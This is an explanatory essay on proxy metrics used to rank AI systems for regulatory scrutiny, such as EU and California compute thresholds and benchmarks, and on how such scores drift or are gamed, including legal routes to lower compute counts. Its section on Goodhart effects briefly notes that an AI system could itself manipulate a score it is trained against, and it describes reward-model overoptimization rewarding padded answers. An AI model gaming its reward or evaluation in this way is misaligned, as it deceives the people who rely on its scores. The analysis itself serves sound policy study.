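# Proxy metrics used to rank AI systems for scrutiny or resources, and how they are gamed

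## Which scores are used to rank AI systems, and what depends on them

A proxy metric is a measurable figure that people use in place of something harder to measure. Regulators, evaluators, developers and funders of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such figures to decide which systems to audit, test, buy or support. For example, a regulator who wants to know which AI models could cause serious harm may look first at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a useful proxy because developers can calculate it fairly easily and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

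Once an audit or a budget depends on a score, the people affected have a reason to change that score, even if nothing else about the system changes.

### Why people rank AI systems by a stand-in

Close examination takes a lot of expert time. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies to written requests for information about their safety and security measures, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. Testing each company's models would take far more work, and one company may offer many models.

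The risk from an AI system would be hard to measure directly even with unlimited staff. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts AI with aviation, where US regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. There is little data from past AI incidents, so risk estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on weak points in society. The paper therefore ranks the available measures by how directly they measure risk. A model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Training compute is less direct still, since it is a proxy for capabilities.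 The paper recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

The other reason is that different quantities become measurable at different times, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it needs the estimate for its own budget. It can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and nobody can observe the effect on the public until people are using it. A regulator who waits for the better measurement may be too late for some rules, such as those on how a developer handles training data.

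European regulators take advantage of this early availability. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks), the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run. If the estimate passes the legal limit, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

### The terms

A *composite score* combines several measurements into one number according to chosen weights, such as an average of a model's marks in mathematics, coding and reading. A *threshold* is the value of a proxy metric at which duties, tests or benefits begin. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is normally classed as a *systemic-risk model*, a stricter tier that brings more *scrutiny*, meaning evaluation, audit, reporting or supervision that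 a system receives because of its score. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides models into two groups. Two models at 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may be almost equally risky but face quite different duties, so a developer near the threshold can benefit considerably from a small change in the figure.

*Gaming* means changing a score without a matching change in what the score stands for. For example, a developer who trains a model on leaked test questions raises the model's score without improving its general ability. *Score drift* is a gradual change in what a given score value means, whether or not anyone intends it. As training methods improve, training with 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model than it did a few years earlier. An *exception adjustment* is a change to one system's score, tier or duties outside the general rule.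 The Commission would make one if it agreed that a particular model above 10^25 FLOP did not belong in the stricter tier.

A proxy metric can also misclassify a system when nobody has manipulated the figure. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In one of its examples, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. The model produces text and uses ten times the threshold compute, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose because it does only one narrow job.

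### The main scores in use

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer (staff, revenue), the resources used to build the model (compute, money), the model itself (test results) or its impact (users). Governments have so far relied mostly on compute. The table adds questionnaires, which US and European readers encounter less often, and the scores developers use to allocate compute internally.

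| Score | Who uses it | What it stands for | Who supplies the number | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, under the AI Act | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and through them systemic risk | The developer, by its own estimate | Notification within two weeks, then model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity duties |
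| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | California, under its 2025 law on frontier AI; earlier the US federal government, under an executive order since rescinded | Capabilities at the frontier | The developer | In California, published information about the model and reports of serious safety incidents |
| Developer revenue above $500 million a year | California, in combination with the compute threshold | Ability to bear the cost of heavier duties | The developer, from its accounts | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks |
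| Monthly users, 45 million or more in the EU | European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Reach, and so the scale of possible harm | The platform or search engine | Heavier supervision as a "very large" service |
| Impact questionnaires | Canadian federal government | Likely effect of an automated decision on the people concerned | The department that plans to use the system | An impact level, which fixes the safeguards that the department must adopt |
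| Benchmark averages and capability indices | Customers, investors, research funders and developers; regulators as supporting evidence | General ability | The developer or an outside tester | Sales, investment and reputation; sometimes a place in a regulatory tier |
| Early training results | Developers and their research teams | Performance of the fully trained system | The team that runs the experiment | More compute for the leading runs and an early stop for the others |

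In most of these rows, the party with something to gain or lose supplies the number. How much that matters depends on whether anyone else can check the number. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, a standardised set of test tasks, if they have access to the model. Checking training compute, according to Bommasani and colleagues, may require someone to monitor the computers the developer uses, and the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe from outside.

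The scores also differ in how firmly they determine the consequence. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only *presumed* to have "high impact capabilities". A developer may argue its model out of the stricter tier, and the Commission may place a model there that falls below the threshold. For the second case, Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the data set, benchmark results and reach, with 10,000 registered business users as one mark of high impact. The Act gives these criteria no weights, so officials have to judge them together instead of calculating a composite score. This makes the result harder for developers to predict, whether they want to stay below the line or only want to know where they stand.

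In Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, legislators want thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, the Act's main measure, has limited power to predict risk because it leaves out how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. They would not use it alone.

The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

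### Two directions of incentive

When a high score brings scrutiny, companies have an incentive to keep it low. A developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold benefits from a smaller compute estimate, and an online platform near the threshold of 45 million monthly users benefits from a smaller count. Regulating by estimated risk would create the same incentive. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk could lead companies to produce artificially low estimates, because estimating risk takes so much judgement that a company could reach the answer it wants and still look rigorous.

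People want a high score when it brings them money, customers or compute. These scores usually come from benchmarks, which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word". The article gives two examples of how benchmarks direct the field as well as measure it. In 1987 a speech-recognition benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the leading AI methods did no better than plain statistical ones, and the result helped to bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and interest returned. This history is simplified, and research budgets change for many reasons, but it suggests how much can depend on a test result. The stakes are smaller inside a laboratory, but teams there also want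 high scores, because a team whose training run looks good early gets the compute.

A developer may want a low score on a benchmark at one time and a high score on it at another. Suppose it plans to train a language model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the European Commission, and in the same notification it may argue that the model does not belong in the stricter tier. The usual argument is that the model's capabilities will not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission asks for "actual or forecasted benchmark results" to support this, so a modest result helps. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end when the developer is told of the decision, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. At launch, though, the developer will want a high result, possibly on the same benchmark, to show customers and investors that the model competes with the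 best.

This conflict offers some protection, because a developer who advertises a frontier-level score supplies evidence against its own request, but the protection is limited. A benchmark result depends on which version of the model the tester ran, how long the model could work on each task, and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records the result. A developer can therefore make a cautious forecast before training and publish the best configuration's score afterwards without either figure being false. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also strongly advises developers to submit further information, such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the tools it will use, which officials can use to check a suspiciously low forecast. This analysis is based on the rules and does not prove that any developer has acted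 on the incentive.

Companies also have conflicting incentives over revenue and user numbers. A company that wants to stay under a regulatory threshold usually has investors or advertisers who want to see growth. It will rarely give up real customers to avoid paperwork, so it is tempted to change how it counts them.

### Three reasons why a score misleads

Deliberate gaming is only one way a score can stop tracking what it stands for, and the definition above is narrower than everyday use of the word. If a developer stays under 10^25 FLOP by training a smaller model that really is less capable, it has responded to the rule, perhaps to its own disadvantage. This isn't gaming, because the score still tracks capability. The developer is gaming the threshold if it reaches the same capability as before but arranges the work so that less of the compute counts, because the score then no longer reflects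 what the model can do.

Honest measurement choices can have an effect of the same size. The European Commission asks developers to report compute to two significant figures and to describe any approximations they made where they lacked precise information. Two careful engineers could disagree by ten per cent, which is enough to put a model on either side of a compute threshold. Regulators make such choices as well. The Commission changed its 10^23 threshold after a public consultation because several of its original reference models came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, and it decided that these were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

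Changes in technology also alter what a score means, even when the number and the rule stay the same. Bommasani and colleagues note that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and that developers have shifted some computation from training to the moment when a user asks a question, which a training threshold does not count. They add that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and large-scale synthetic data make it hard to say which computation belongs to which model. The European Commission accepts that it must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological developments require it.

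The causes can also overlap. A company may adopt distillation because it saves money, and later discover that it also keeps the count low. Outsiders cannot tell this company from one that chose distillation to keep the count low. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because penalties may deter cheating but do not fix an outdated threshold.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers can use theoretical models to work out when an incentive is strong enough to stop a score from tracking what it is meant to measure, but not how often this happens in practice. Technical and legal analysis can identify ways to game a rule. In experiments, researchers can raise or lower a score while holding a system's ability fixed, which is good evidence that the score is vulnerable but doesn't show that a company has exploited the weakness. To study what companies do in practice, researchers can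 use statistical audits of public leaderboards (published rankings of models by score), records of the same system under successive scoring rules, and the figures that regulated parties reported. Rule texts specify who may grant an exception and on what grounds, but seldom include how often anyone does.

Direct evidence of intent is rare. Bommasani and colleagues observe, in discussing whistleblowers, that most information about developers' practices is information the developers chose to release, and a company is unlikely to publish its reasons for picking the more convenient method of counting. A cluster of reported figures just below a threshold would be equally consistent with deliberate avoidance and with companies building slightly smaller models to save money. Without internal documents or testimony, an outsider often cannot tell which explanation is right.

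## Theoretical models of why a score stops tracking what it measures

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is too strong if taken literally. AI developers have competed on benchmarks for decades, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults. A regulator or funder therefore needs to know how, and how much, the relationship between score and goal weakens.

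Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a metric stops tracking a goal. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and selects every case where M reaches a cut-off. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection, or someone's response to it, breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. For an AI regulator, G might be risk and M training compute, while for a funder, G might be general ability and M a benchmark average.

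### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The regressional variant follows from measurement error alone. Every imperfect score is partly error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks cases with large errors. Suppose score and risk are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.7. Systems that score 2 standard deviations above average then have an expected risk of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average. Their actual risks vary around 1.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so only about one in five has a risk of 2 or more. Likewise, only about one in five systems whose risk is 2 standard deviations above average scores 2 or more, and a regulator who examines only systems with such scores misses the rest.

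*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because the regulator can use Bayes's rule to calculate how far to discount a score. Here the regulator would multiply each score by 0.7. This corrects the estimates of risk but doesn't change the ranking, so the regulator still audits the same systems. Discounting changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, for example when one model has answered 50 test questions and another 5,000. The error in the top scores also grows when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result.

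These figures assume a normal distribution, in which very large errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation, M = G + error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect in the normal case. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G correlate negatively among the top scores. Something like this could happen on a leaderboard where most scores are off by a point or two but a few models have memorised the test and are off by thirty. Those models would take the top places, and a funder who gave compute to the top five could do worse than one who chose from a little further down.

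In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five. A higher score reflects greater ability up to 95, but beyond that a model can gain only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, so a score of 99 suggests that the model was exposed to the key.

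Regulators can run into the same variant when they extrapolate. If they fit a simple curve relating compute to capability on models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP and apply it at 10^26, an effect too small to notice in the original range may dominate at the larger scale. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional error because the change can be sharp.

Causal effects arise when someone changes the metric, or something connected with it, without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of training AI systems against an imperfect score, illustrates this with the length of answers. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good. A reward model, which developers train to predict how people will rate an answer, may therefore give longer answers higher scores. A system trained against it then gives longer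 answers that are no better. A ranking of chatbots that relied on the same signal would reward padded answers.

Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which an action helps but still makes the metric less reliable. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, the pupils' marks on two different tests may both improve, but the marks will probably correlate less, because test-taking skill affects both and no longer varies much between pupils. Similarly, once every developer has trained its models to handle multiple-choice questions, a good result on one multiple-choice benchmark is a poorer guide to the result on another.

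The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. It comes closest to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the regulator has offered a reward. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

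The second party could also be the AI system itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

Gaming is adversarial, whereas the other three variants can occur when everyone acts honestly.

### Effort moves to the measured task

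Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a score can distort work even when it is accurate. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could teach the narrow skills in the tests. They add that in 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her classes the answers.

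In the model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and more effort on one task usually makes effort on the others more costly. The employer can measure only some of the tasks. Take the simplest case, with one task that the employer measures perfectly and one that it can't measure at all. The best rate of reward for the measured task is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and d = 0.5, the best reward is 6. With d = 1.25 it is zero, even though the measurement is perfect. If the two tasks help each other, d is negative, and the employer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself.

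Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Their proof requires the agent to be willing to do some work without any incentive, as most teachers presumably are. It's less clear that the result carries over to AI companies. A laboratory can put its safety team on a fixed budget, but the reward for doing well on a public leaderboard comes from customers and investors, so nobody sets it.

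A developer can raise a composite score by improving only the component that takes the least effort. Suppose that an index is the unweighted mean of a model's scores in coding, mathematics, reading and safety, and that raising each score by one point takes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort respectively. Raising only the coding score by 20 points takes 20 units and lifts the index by 5. Raising all four scores by 5 points lifts the index by the same amount but takes 75 units. The developer might even take effort away from the other three areas. If their scores each fell by 4 points while coding rose by 20, the index would still rise by 2, although the model had become worse in three of the four areas.

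The coding gain may be real. It misleads only people who take the index as a sign of general improvement, but that is how people usually take it. Branford and Kraft cite experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi (2025) in which averaging over an unbalanced benchmark hid weaknesses in the subjects with few questions.

### Behaviour at a threshold

A threshold concentrates the incentive in one place. Suppose that scrutiny begins at a score of 100, that a developer gains 10 by avoiding it, and that each unit of reduction in the score costs 0.5. Call the score that a system would have if nothing depended on it its natural value, n. The developer gains by moving just below the line if

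0.5 × (n − 100) < 10, that is, if n < 120.

A developer whose system has a natural value of 110 pays 5 to save 10. At 130 it would pay 15, so it accepts the scrutiny. Developers of systems with natural values from 100 up to 120 therefore report scores just below 100. If there is one system at each whole number, 20 systems move below the threshold, and nobody reports a score between 100 and 119. The width of this gap is the benefit of avoiding scrutiny (10) divided by the cost of lowering the score by one point (0.5), which is 20. Doubling the burden of scrutiny or halving the cost of adjusting the score would double the gap.

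Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied this pattern in Pakistani income tax records from 2006 to 2008, when moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. They found a pile-up of taxpayers below the cut-offs and too few above them, as the model predicts. In 2008 the government offered wage earners an alternative schedule that applied the higher rate only to income above the cut-off. Where this removed the jump in the tax bill, the pile-up and the gap disappeared.

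In the AI example, if duties grew by 0.4 for each unit above 100 instead of arriving all at once, a developer would give up 0.5 to avoid 0.4 in duties for each unit it moved down, so none would move. Gradual duties may be hard to write, however, because a company can't easily carry out part of an audit.

### Setting the line in anticipation

A regulator who expects gaming can allow for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The Contestant sees the rule, knows what it would cost to change its own features, and makes whatever change leaves it best off. The Jury scores a point if its decision is correct for the Contestant's *original* features. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school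 starts counting books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers near a regulatory threshold, although they want to stay under the line and the paper's Contestants want to get over it. The Jury should shift the line by the distance that Contestants will pay to move, which is 20 units in the example above. If the regulator lowers the line from 100 to 80, developers of systems from 80 up to 100 pay to get under it. Those at 100 or above would have to pay at least 10 to save 10, so they stay put and receive scrutiny. This restores the separation at 100 that the regulator wanted.

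Hardt and colleagues also show that the Jury loses nothing by weighting each feature of a composite score in proportion to the effort needed to change it, provided that effort is linear and an agent can offset a rise in one feature by letting another fall. For the index of four subjects, the weights would be 1, 2, 4 and 8 fifteenths. Twenty extra points in coding would then lift the index by only 1.3, and raising the index by one point would take the developer 15 units of effort in any subject. The developer would have no reason to favor the easiest subject, but the weights would reflect how hard each subject is to improve, which may have little to do with how much it matters to users.

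Finding the best rule is feasible only when costs have a fairly simple structure. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies the wider class of problems in which a prediction changes what it predicts, also treats finding the global optimum as intractable. A rough model of costs may still be enough. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method classified more accurately than a standard one, even when they had estimated the spammers' costs badly and the spammers gamed the rule only a little.

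### The cost to systems that should have passed

Lowering the line to 80 leads developers of systems with natural values between 80 and 100 to spend resources avoiding scrutiny that was never meant for those systems. The table shows the example with the line at three positions and one system at each whole number.

| Line | Systems at 100 or above that escape scrutiny | Systems below 100 whose developers must pay | Total that those developers pay |
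|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 95 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that this trade-off is general under broad assumptions about costs. They define *social burden* as the average cost that deserving cases must bear to get the right decision. Any rule that is more accurate against strategic behaviour than the ordinary rule also has a higher social burden, and the most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the reasonable choices. They argue that an institution should usually choose a line between these two extremes. In the example, moving the line from 100 to 90 catches ten more risky systems and costs harmless ones 22.5, while moving it from 90 to 80 catches another ten and costs harmless ones a further 72.5.

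Milli and colleagues show that the burden can also fall unequally: if one group needs more effort to make the same change, a stricter rule widens the gap in burden between that group and the others. Suppose that each unit of reduction takes a small AI company 1 unit of effort and a large one 0.5, perhaps because the small company has fewer engineers to rearrange a training run. With the line at 80, the small company will lower a system's value only if its natural value is below 90. Its harmless systems between 90 and 100 receive scrutiny, while a large competitor's identical systems avoid it.

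One group may also start further from the cut-off than another. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. In their calculations, a lender that raised its cut-off to guard against gaming would therefore increase the burden on reliable black borrowers more than on reliable white borrowers.

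Researchers have tried to design scoring rules that account for social outcomes and encourage real improvement. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term to a classifier's training objective that lets its designer give up some accuracy for a better social outcome. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2019) work on rules that encourage useful effort. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) distinguishes the score a firm can see from a person's true qualification, which the firm can't see, and looks for rules that make improving more attractive than gaming.

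### What the models assume

Hardt and colleagues judge the Jury's decision against the Contestant's original features, so they in effect assume that every change is cosmetic. This is reasonable for unread books, but a developer may also get from 110 to 99 by training a smaller and less capable model. In that case, the threshold of 100 has already reduced risk, and lowering it to 80 would only burden harmless systems. Kleven and Waseem could partly separate real from cosmetic changes because employers also reported wages to the tax authority. They estimated that about two-thirds of wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. A regulator that relies on a developer's own estimate of its compute has no second record to check it against.

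The standard models also assume that everyone knows the rule. Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, so secrecy is not a dependable defence. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies agents who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, and concludes that a firm can go wrong by designing its rule as if agents knew it. In the example, the lower line works only if developers know about it. If the regulator secretly moves the line to 80 while developers still believe it is at 100, the systems between 80 and 100 stay where they are, and all 20 receive scrutiny that they should have escaped.

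The most doubtful assumption in these models is that people respond rationally. Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that people make the best possible response, and suggest that an institution tighten its rule gradually as people learn to game it. Kleven and Waseem tested the assumption at incomes just above tax cut-offs, where a person could have worked less and taken home more. If everyone responded rationally, nobody would have an income in that range, yet about 90 per cent of the wage earners there, and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed, had not moved below the cut-off. Taxpayers who had filed before made this mistake less often. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) therefore models the range above such a cut-off as thinned out rather than empty. A thinned-out range is harder to detect than an empty one, particularly among AI models, which are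 far less numerous than taxpayers.

AI companies employ lawyers and know where the thresholds are, so they may respond more readily than Pakistani wage earners did. But the 20 systems in the example moved because of the assumed benefit of 10 and unit cost of 0.5, and outsiders don't know either figure for a real developer. The share of developers that respond also affects which rule is better. If only one developer in ten responded, a line at 100 would let two risky systems escape scrutiny, whereas a line at 80 would bring scrutiny to 18 harmless ones.

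## Technical and legal analysis of training compute as a filter

A compute threshold is worth gaming only if a developer can lower its compute figure without weakening its model. In principle this should be difficult, because a model needs the computation to learn. In practice, the difficulty depends on which computation the rules count and how closely training compute still tracks what a model can do.

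### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue in detail for using training compute as a filter. They start from *scaling laws*, the regular relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, because people can misuse it in more ways and rely on it more heavily. They accept that none of these three links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If each link had a correlation of 0.9 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. In the earlier example of regressional error, which had a similar correlation, a regulator missed about four in five of the systems whose risk was two standard deviations above average.

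The other reasons given for using compute as a filter are practical. Cloud companies can check a customer's compute from the hardware it uses, without seeing its data or the design of its model. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices.

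They also argue that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model, and the lower compute figure reflects that. By contrast, a developer might lower a benchmark score with little effect on the model's real abilities. The argument depends on the architecture and training algorithm staying the same.

Heim and Koessler would therefore use a compute threshold to decide which models a developer must report and test, and use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. They think most rules on AI, such as those on copyright or hiring discrimination, shouldn't depend on compute.

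How developers count compute may matter even where no statute sets a threshold. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law.

### The case against, and the replies

Hooker concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much of the same case to policymakers. Hooker led Cohere's research arm at the time, and Cohere develops language models, so the company has an interest in where governments set the thresholds.

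Critics of training compute as a filter mainly object that compute no longer determines capability. Developers now get large improvements from cleaner data, better architectures and further training after the main run. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters.

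These examples compare parameter counts, but compute depends just as much on the quantity of training data. The European Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of eight small models. One with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. So a small model that outperforms a large one did not necessarily take less compute to train.

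Heim and Koessler reply that training methods improve gradually, and that a regulator can adjust the threshold accordingly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is compatible with Hooker's examples, which involve models trained with less compute. A threshold can pick out the leading models of its day even if it ranks ordinary models badly, but only if regulators keep adjusting it.

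Cohere's other main objection is that capability doesn't determine risk. A model that searches a historical archive may be harmless, while a similar one that summarises patients' clinical notes could injure someone. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a live wire. Heim and Koessler agree that lawmakers should regulate such uses of AI directly, but they still want a filter for models that people can adapt to almost any purpose, since nobody can list those uses in advance.

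Hooker also finds that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and some harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, occur far below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right threshold is uncertain, but they treat this as a reason for precaution and would raise the threshold if the models above it turned out to be safe.

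### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Take an imaginary model with 120 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

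6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 6 per cent below the EU threshold.

The European Commission also lets developers estimate training compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. Suppose the same developer used 10,000 chips for 28 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an average utilisation of 40 per cent, the result is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 42 per cent, it is just over 10^25. A difference of two percentage points in utilisation, which varies throughout the run, would therefore put the model in the stricter tier.

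The Commission accepts any method that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25. An inspector could use the developer's documented assumptions to help tell a convenient estimate from a careful one.

Some designs need a different formula. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to only some of its component networks, so multiplying by all the parameters would overstate the computation. Cohere raises the related problem of systems that pass the output of one model to another. Adding up the compute of every component may exaggerate the risk, while counting each component separately may understate it.

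### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes the compute used for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to capabilities, but it lists exceptions.

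Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the data is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer doesn't count that compute, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. As worded, this exemption applies regardless of who published the data.

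When a developer distils a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student", the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer instead copies the teacher's parameters into the new model as a starting point, the Commission includes the compute used to produce them. Two developers could therefore use the same large model and report very different totals.

Developers may also leave out the compute for training reward models, which score answers during later stages of training, and for failed experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned. If a developer trains three full versions of a model and releases the best, it's less clear whether it must count the compute for the other two. Those versions contributed to the choice, as the 90 discarded samples did, but the developer could also describe them as experiments that taught its staff something.

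The table applies these rules to the imaginary model of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, adding one activity at a time. The quantities are invented. The synthetic data is 10 trillion tokens generated by a 100-billion-parameter model, at about two operations per parameter per token.

| Added activity | Compute used | Total under the EU guidelines | Total if all development compute counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
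| Further training equal to a fifth of pre-training | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data, a tenth of it kept | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The same synthetic data, publicly accessible | 2.0 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Failed experiments or a reward model | 2.0 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| A teacher model for distillation | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |

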